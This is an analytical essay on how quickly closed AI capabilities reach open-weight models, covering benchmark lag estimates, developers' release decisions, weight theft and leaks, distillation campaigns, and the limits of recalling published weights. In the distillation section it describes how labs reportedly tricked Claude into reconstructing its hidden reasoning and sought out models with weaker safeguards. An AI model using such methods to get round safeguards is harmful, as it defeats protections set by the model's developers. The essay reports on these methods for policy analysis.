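CAISI's scale is based on the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4-Pro solved half the tasks of a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

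CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4-Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones, so its own estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

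The lag also depends on the task. When Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. A week later, a joint team from the British and American governments' testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also produced no exploits of the most severe kind in 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20.

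Three more estimates concern particular models: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who measured it | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
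| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months on hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months on hacking |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

All of these estimates use closed models that the public can buy access to, and the leading labs have stronger models they haven't released. Still, an ability that first appeared in a closed product has usually reached open weights within three to eight months.

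The lag stays short only because some developer keeps publishing open models, so it doesn't show how fast the technology would spread by itself. If every developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow by one day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. No better open model appeared over the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days.

### Who has published strong models

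At least 14 developers published capable general-purpose models in 2025 and 2026.

| Country | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, Z.ai | 8 |
| United States | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | 5 |
| France | Mistral | 1 |

Developers release open-weight models often. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covers Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in one monthly round-up. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 more notable releases from mid-June to mid-July, including Tencent's Hy3.

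Only five of the 14 developers have clearly come within about six months of the closed frontier, and OpenAI is a borderline sixth. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon did so by Raschka's figures, Z.ai by CAISI's, and Alibaba by Epoch AI's scores for the Qwen3 model that Alibaba published in July 2025.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It said it wanted to help people in emerging markets and smaller organisations that might lack the money or flexibility to use proprietary models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that one factor in the decision was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini from six months earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days after gpt-oss and kept private, scored 150.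 Qwen3 had already reached 146 with open weights in July, so gpt-oss did not raise the highest score among models people could download.

Google similarly releases Gemma 4, whose main model has 31 billion weights, but keeps its much stronger Gemini models private. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips people run them on, so it gains from cheap models much as Meta's advertising business does. Mistral is the only European company on the list. Amazon (2026) reports scores of 59% for Mistral Large 4, 74% for Ergo and 78% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a programming test.

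Amazon published the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, saying customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and train them on their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that these customers particularly wanted an open model from an American provider.

In most months from January to July 2026, Chinese developers released much larger open models than American companies did. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites a Hugging Face report showing that the largest Chinese open model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months.

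### What it costs to join them

The final training run for a model like gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 would cost about $8 million to $17 million in computing. Epoch AI estimates that each of the three took between 4 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for an earlier model, V3, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the same efficiency, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or about 12 weeks on 2,048 GPUs. The cost range assumes $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the prices that applied to LLaMA. Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate for GPT-5 is 13 times as much compute, which would cost $110 million to $220 million at the same efficiency and prices.

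These sums leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and other expenses. They are also for models from 2025, and the largest open models have since grown. But Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and it made GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open model of its day. Dozens of technology companies could afford to do what Z.ai did. Few have, which suggests that expertise, access to chips and a reason to publish matter more than the price of one training run.

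How quickly another developer could release an equivalent model depends on what it already has. A lab with an equally good closed model can upload it within days, so Google or ByteDance could replace almost any open model if it chose to. A lab with the staff and chips but no suitable model needs several months. Meta, with a budget few companies could match, took more than nine months from setting up its new lab to launching Muse Spark.

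The sceptics' claim that few companies publish such models is therefore more persuasive than their claim that few can. A company's willingness to publish can also rise or fall much faster than its abilities.

### How quickly one open model replaces another

How much an open release such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 mattered depends on how soon another developer would otherwise have published an equally good model. The lag behind closed models doesn't measure this, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate. The table pairs strong open models with later ones from different companies that scored at least as high.

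| Open model (score) | Published | Rival that matched it (score) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated (142.2) | 28 May 2025 | Qwen3-235B, updated (145.8) | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B, updated (145.8) | 25 July 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 129 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 1 December 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | 70 days |
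| GLM-5.1 (149.9) | 7 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 13 days |

The average wait is about 65 days. The true waits may have been shorter, because Epoch AI leaves out models with too few benchmark results, and its scores are uncertain by several points. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came within 0.2 points of Qwen3-235B nearly a month before DeepSeek-V3.2 passed it. But the waits would have been longer if the rivals learned something from the model they were replacing.

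This is good evidence that if one company withheld its model, another would release an equivalent. But every model in the table is Chinese, so it is no evidence of what would happen if Beijing stopped all Chinese companies from releasing their models.

Amazon published Ergo 127 days after Kimi K3's weights came out. Ergo must score higher than K3 on the index Raschka used, because closed models had passed K3's score by late April 2026 but did not reach Ergo's until June. So if no Chinese lab had published anything that summer, and Amazon had acted the same way, people would have waited at most about four months for an open model as good as K3. That is much longer than 16 days, but the wait would have to be years for the spread of K3's abilities to be clearly a Chinese choice.

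### What happened when Meta stopped

Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights, pulled back after April 2025 and released no new flagship for more than a year. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on this question. If open models had depended on Meta, they should have fallen far behind.

Open-weight models fell at most slightly further behind the frontier. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months for early 2026. Chinese developers took Meta's place. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that in 2025 Llama came to an end and Qwen became the default choice for many kinds of work.

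The experiment is seriously flawed because Meta stopped releasing open models after DeepSeek had overtaken it, so the models it would have published in 2025 might have added little. The loss would be greater if a company stopped while it was well ahead.

Muse Spark is a better test because Meta built it and then withheld its weights. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1. When Meta launched it on 8 April 2026, GLM-5.1 had been the best open model in the table for one day, with 149.9. Publishing the weights would therefore have immediately closed much of the gap between open and closed models.

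Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed delayed the spread of its general abilities by between about two weeks and four months, depending on how strictly we define a substitute. Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range that overlaps heavily with Muse Spark's. By a stricter standard, the first substitute was Kimi K3, whose weights came out 110 days after Muse Spark's launch. By Raschka's method, K3 scored higher than any closed model available before late April, which should include Muse Spark.

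No American company filled Meta's place as quickly. According to Interconnects, gpt-oss was strong enough that the United States might have the smartest open models again in 2026, but in early December the best American one was still about three months behind the best Chinese one. Someone who only wants a capable model may not care where it comes from, but a US government agency barred from using Chinese models would have found Meta much harder to replace.

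### What downloads can show

Hugging Face's download count is the most common evidence that Chinese companies have replaced Meta. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen. Fortune reported that these took place over six months, but according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), the figure is a cumulative total across all platforms. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* gives Hugging Face's narrower count for the first seven months of the year.

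| Models | Downloads from Hugging Face, January to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen | about 2,045 million |
| Google's | 418 million |
| Meta's | 227 million |

Even by the narrower count, Qwen has nine times as many downloads as Meta's models. But a download is only a request for a model's files, so downloads don't show how many people use a model. If a company's test server fetches the same small Qwen model every night, it adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user, while a hospital that downloads a large model once for 5,000 employees adds only one download.

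Downloads are also a poor measure of how much people use models near the frontier, because few people have the hardware to run them. Hugging Face (2026) found that small models still dominate real-world use. For large models, the amount of text they process is a better measure. Zhang reports that in one week of August, Chinese models processed about half of the 69 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models. That figure covers only one service, and some of the Chinese models may be closed.

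Counts of derivative models have a different weakness, which is that a developer who can adapt a model may not be able to train a new one. Developers had posted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by the summer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the site's download history up to August 2025. Drawing on that work, Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adapt models that a company has already published. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, they could keep improving the existing Qwen models, but few of them could train the next one.

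Downloads show which models developers have built their habits and tools around. To learn whether Qwen was replaceable, we would need to know what its users would have chosen without it. Many would probably have managed with Gemma or an older Llama, but download counts don't measure how much worse off they would have been.

### Ten imaginary developers

A simple calculation shows how one company's decision can matter very little when several companies' decisions together matter a great deal. Imagine ten developers that could each publish an equivalent model this year. Each does so with probability 0.3, independently of the others. These numbers are purely illustrative. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

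1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup>.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 7 | 92% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first developer to rule out publishing lowers the chance that an equivalent model becomes public by about one percentage point. Its managers could reasonably conclude that they had given up something valuable for almost nothing. If seven developers reason this way and publish, the model is certain to be public, whereas the chance is 66% if all seven hold back. Each further withdrawal lowers the chance by more than the one before, and the last lowers it by 30 points.

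Companies find it hard to act together because each does better if the others hold back and it publishes. A government can make the decision for all of them. Suppose that eight of the ten are in one country, whose government blocks all eight with probability 0.5. The chance that somebody publishes is then

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 51% = 74%.

If the government is certain to block the eight developers within its reach, the chance that another developer releases an equivalent model falls to 51%, because only two of the ten could still release one. Having eight of ten developers under one government is not far from reality, since eight of the 14 real developers are Chinese, as are four of the six strongest.

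The assumption that each developer has a 30% chance of publishing its next model is much less realistic. DeepSeek's chance is far higher and Anthropic's far lower. One developer that is almost sure to publish raises the chance of replacement more than several that might, so replacement could be nearly certain even with very few developers, if one is like DeepSeek. The chance of replacement would then depend heavily on the mood of that company's leaders, its investors and its government.

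### Do developers decide independently?

The calculation assumes that developers' choices are independent, but real companies watch each other closely. Suppose the industry favours openness in half of all years, when each developer has a 50% chance of publishing, and that in the other years each has a 10% chance. Each developer still publishes 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten publishes falls from 97% to 83%. If all ten always made the same decision, it would fall to 30%, the same as for one company.

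Imitation also gives some developers much more influence than others. Suppose one of the ten is a leader, and each of the other nine publishes with probability 0.1 if the leader holds back. The chance that at least one of them publishes a replacement is then 61%. If they all decided independently, each with a 0.3 probability of publishing, the chance would be 96%.

DeepSeek looked like such a leader in 2025. Its success with R1 prompted open releases by Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, and Z.ai credits it too. Moonshot also closely followed DeepSeek's published V3 design when it built Kimi K2. If DeepSeek had kept its work private, other labs might have been less willing to publish, and their models might have been worse or come later.

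A single event that affected every company could have the same effect as imitation. If someone used an open model to shut down a hospital system, lawyers at all 14 companies would reconsider their next release in the same week, and a calculation that treated the companies as 14 independent chances of a release would be badly wrong.

But developers can also do the opposite of what the leader does, as in the fourth step of the replacement argument. If the leader's holding back raised each of the other nine developers' probability of publishing to, say, 0.4, the chance of a replacement would rise to 99%. Amazon's explanation of Ergo fits this pattern, since Amazon said that customers wanted an American open model and the existing ones were weak.

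By 2026, the case that other developers would have released equivalent models depended less on imitation. Moonshot and Z.ai had built businesses around open models and would have had their own reasons to continue if DeepSeek had stopped. A company with paying customers for an open model has more to lose by closing it than one that released a model because others did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding and agentic work behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

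It is harder to guess how American companies would respond if Beijing blocked every Chinese release. OpenAI would lose one of its reasons for publishing, because there would be no new Chinese open models for the world to build on. With fewer models to choose from, Amazon's customers might want Ergo's successor even more. The two developers in the example that the government can't reach might therefore publish with a probability well below or well above 0.3.

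## Would leaks, theft or distillation have spread the same capabilities?

A closed model's capabilities can spread even if no developer publishes an equivalent. Zuckerberg relied on this in his 2024 letter when he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes his claim that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy".

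According to TIME, Zuckerberg also predicted in the letter that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while startups and universities would not. He may have been right that secrecy fails against a determined government, but by his own account, theft would not give the public access to the models, as releasing Llama did.

### Leaked weights

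In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. An anonymous user linked to its files on 4chan, where LLaMA had leaked the previous March. The Decoder reported that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantized and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak but didn't prevent it.

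Mistral had given the weights to a customer, much as Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, so neither leaker had to break in. Mistral had also started from weights that Meta had published, so even this leak depended on an open release. The leak probably brought public access to similar capabilities forward by less than three months, since on 18 April Meta published Llama 3, which Zuckerberg thought was better than any other open model.

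Customers who use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an API can't leak the weights, though an employee could. But such leaks cannot have added much to what people can download. The best open models have usually trailed the closed ones by three to eight months, and that gap would have almost disappeared if copies of the best closed models were circulating widely. We can't tell from the gap whether anyone has stolen such weights, because testers might ignore illegal copies and a thief might keep one private.

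### Theft

How easily a model can be stolen depends on the thief and on the developer's security. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the problem in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company that one co-author runs, they identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, could use each. The study also defines five levels of security.

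Ordinary security practices, such as strict login controls, may be enough to stop an opportunist. A company that wants to resist a major intelligence agency has to plan for bribed employees, tampered equipment and software flaws that only the agency knows about. It may also have to restrict its own researchers' access to the weights, which slows their work. Zuckerberg's claim that theft is "relatively easy" therefore partly reflected how much expense and inconvenience companies had been willing to accept.

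A large model is a little harder to steal. Muse Spark Open, at roughly 1,630 gigabytes, would not fit on an ordinary thumb drive. If a company limited traffic leaving its servers to 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 45 hours to copy the model, and someone might notice.

A state that stole a model's weights would have good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would give the same abilities to its enemies, reveal the theft, and help the victim find out how it happened. It might also bring sanctions. These reasons grow stronger as models become more useful to armies and intelligence agencies. Nevo told VentureBeat that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years. A state might still publish a stolen model to ruin the company that made it, if it valued that more than its own advantage.

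Criminals are more likely to publish stolen weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people linked to the ShinyHunters group, who steal companies' data and threaten to leak it unless the victim pays. In one case they put stolen material on a public website to increase the pressure. A gang with a model's weights could do the same, and the release would be permanent. But reputable cloud companies would refuse to host the model, so its main users would be people with their own hardware and little concern for the law.

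### How distillation works

A lab that uses distillation doesn't need to steal anyone's weights. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, … *y*<sub>n</sub>, training reduces the sum

−log *p*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) − log *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − … − log *p*(*y*<sub>n</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>n−1</sub>),

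where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The Stanford team made Alpaca this way, and companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

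A model trained on another model's output usually learns more from its reasoning than from its final answers, so closed developers try to hide the reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to it, which the customer's software sends back when the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning text. Alibaba reportedly added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

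A lab can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude to grade answers against rubrics to guide reinforcement learning. The student model then learns from its own attempts and isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

To distil a model such as Claude, a company must already have a good base model, engineers and chips, which rules out most of the people who download open weights.

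### The accusations and the replies

American companies have complained about distillation by Chinese labs since early 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That month Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of further campaigns since February. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges with Claude.

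| Lab | Announced in February 2026 | Announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

These campaigns can be hard to notice. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 25,000 accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send.

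According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their models had written them. This would have given them realistic questions as well as good answers. It would also mean that some users praised Kimi for answers Claude wrote, though it would not affect tests run on Kimi's downloaded weights.

The US government sided with the companies. In an April memo, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms and judged that Beijing probably knew (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement"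 of the firms' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim that Chinese firms had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered Global Times when it covered the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

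Anthropic competes with these labs and favours export controls on chips, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress comes from copying. Outsiders can't check most of its data. But its accusations are specific. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched MiniMax's traffic to that company's public release plans. Several Chinese labs probably distilled Claude on a large scale.

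It is much less clear how much distillation helped these labs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only about three times as many as the Stanford team used for Alpaca, and cannot alone explain a leading model. The later counts are far larger, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that training on fewer exchanges than these labs collected could significantly improve coding and reasoning. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on the practice.

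Kimi K3 has caused the most argument. Days after Moonshot launched it on 16 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) complained of a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. In September OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a distillation campaign, but without hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Some of the exchanges that Anthropic counted also came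 too late to have influenced K3.

### Copying an ability and publishing it

Even if all the accusations are true, they would explain how a lab caught up, but not why it released its model openly. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba published its 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but kept Qwen3.7-Max private, so it made opposite release decisions for two models allegedly trained on Claude's reasoning.

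Labs also choose whether to distill. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report, and it remains one of China's leading AI companies. Even if it had distilled its closed models from Claude, the public wouldn't have the weights.

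A company whose model is being distilled also has some control. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Fable, which it does sell, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Z.ai was preparing GLM-5.3 at the time. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking.

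One company's precautions may therefore achieve little while a competitor sells a similar product with fewer safeguards. Filtering out dangerous topics may not be enough either. Anthropic found that distilling general reasoning can improve a student model's abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects.

Uren doubts that anything short of a near-total ban would stop distillation. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and resellers supply them through false identities and networks of accounts. When an identity check requires a live person, agents sometimes travel to poor countries to recruit one. Resellers charge as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because they also sell records of customers' conversations to Chinese model makers, which can therefore obtain Claude's answers without opening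 accounts themselves.

Distillation is a problem for Beijing too. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says that officials discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties could give a closed Qwen model some protection, but they would be very hard to enforce for a model that anyone can download and query in private.

### Papers and people

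A lab can learn another company's methods from published research, without using that company's model outputs. Nearly every leading language model uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's published V3 design. But papers rarely describe every failed experiment or all the small decisions about data that make a training run succeed.

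People take what they know with them when they change jobs. According to Contrary Research, by January 2024 Mistral had hired more than half of the team behind Meta's first LLaMA. Mistral had published its own first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Stricter limits on access to LLaMA's weights would not have prevented this. Employees can also steal files. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

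This kind of spread is the hardest to stop, but it can be slow. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3, though experienced staff can shorten the wait. Either way, the immediate result is another developer that knows how to build the model, and that developer may keep its weights private, as OpenAI did.

### If nobody had published weights

Suppose that every developer since 2023 had kept its weights private. Elm is an imaginary lab in that world, and it sells access to a leading model through an API. Foreign governments steal such a model once every two years on average and publish 2% of what they steal. Criminals steal one every ten years and publish 40%. Theft then makes the model public at a rate of

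0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.05 per year,

or once in 20 years. Rival labs are much faster. With the help of distillation, papers and new staff, they produce two equivalent models a year. If we relax the assumption of total secrecy and let them publish a share *q* of these models, the expected wait for a public copy is

1 / (0.05 + 2*q*) years.

| Share of equivalent models that rivals publish | Expected wait for a public copy |
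|---|---|
| 50% | 11 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| None | 20 years |

In every row, the first rival catches up after an average of six months. The public's wait depends almost entirely on what the rivals then do. Doubling both rates of theft would shorten the wait in the first row by about two weeks.

These numbers are invented, and 20 years is almost certainly too long. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so a university or a small company would eventually build one and might publish it. A single theft could also end the wait at any time, but Elm's next model would stay private until someone stole that too.

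Without open releases, a few governments and perhaps one or two dozen companies would probably have had models close to the frontier within months of one another. Everyone else would have used them through apps and APIs, and far fewer people could have altered them. Alpaca's developers could still have bought 52,000 answers from OpenAI, but without LLaMA or another open model, they would have had no good model to train on them.

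## What can still be reversed once weights are public?

Nobody can take back models that are already published, but each new release is a separate decision. A company or a government can stop new releases, as Meta did for more than a year after Llama 4. How much that achieves depends on how fast the published models go out of date and how many people need newer ones.

### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. According to Lawfare, officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The United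 States had applied export controls to AI chips before, but never to a model.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The legal basis was uncertain because, as the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out, the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. But the order took effect within hours and was just as easy to undo. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

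On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply, though Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order.

Suppose officials had found a dangerous fault in GLM-5.2 instead. Even if Hugging Face and American cloud companies had dropped the model, people would still have had saved copies. If 1,000 people had copies and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that every copy would disappear would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). On average ten copies would survive, and anyone with one could make more. Z.ai could publish a corrected version, but the people most interested in the fault would keep the old one.

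Derivative models make released models even harder to recall. In a joint report on Chinese models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen warned that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. One of their examples is Composer 2, the main model in the American coding tool Cursor. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Before then, an official trying to remove Moonshot's models from American software would not have known to check Cursor.

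Still, few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most who want it depend on a company that hosts it. A government can put K3 out of reach of most users in its country by making its cloud companies drop the model, but it can't cut off an army or a rich criminal group that has its own hardware.

### How quickly an old model stops mattering

Programmers switch to newer models quickly. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week ending 22 November were all Chinese and had all come out since late April. One recent version of a DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens.

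If developers stopped releasing weights, the models already public would lose much of their appeal within a year or so. The best of them would by then be about fifteen months behind the best closed models, instead of three.

How far a model has fallen behind newer ones matters less for some dangers than for others. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are (CNAS (2026)). This is good advice when the target's defences don't improve. A model that can talk a pensioner into sending money to a stranger can probably still do so after better models have appeared.

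| Danger | Would an old model be enough? | What could reduce the danger over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by message or phone | Usually | Better filters and more suspicious targets |
| Attacks on software | Yes, against systems that nobody repairs | Repairs, including those that newer models help to make |
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if it was good enough when published | Control of materials, faster treatments |
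| A military lead over a rival state | Not for long | The rival's newer models |

Software is the most complicated case because defenders can repair it. Suppose that a published model can find 100 flaws in the systems of a bank and of a hospital. If each repairs a fraction *r* of its remaining flaws every month, the number left after *n* months is

100 × (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>.

If a bank and a hospital each start with 100 software flaws, a bank that repairs 20% a month has about 7 left after a year, while a hospital that repairs 3% has about 69. By then, the same model is nearly useless against the bank but keeps most of its value against the hospital. This calculation leaves out flaws introduced by new software, so both totals are probably too low.

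Old weights can also become more dangerous if people write better software for them or train them further. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The attacker used an openly available Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The reports don't prove that the banks would have been safe without that model. But if the attacker ran the model on their own machines, no provider could have cut off their access by closing an account.

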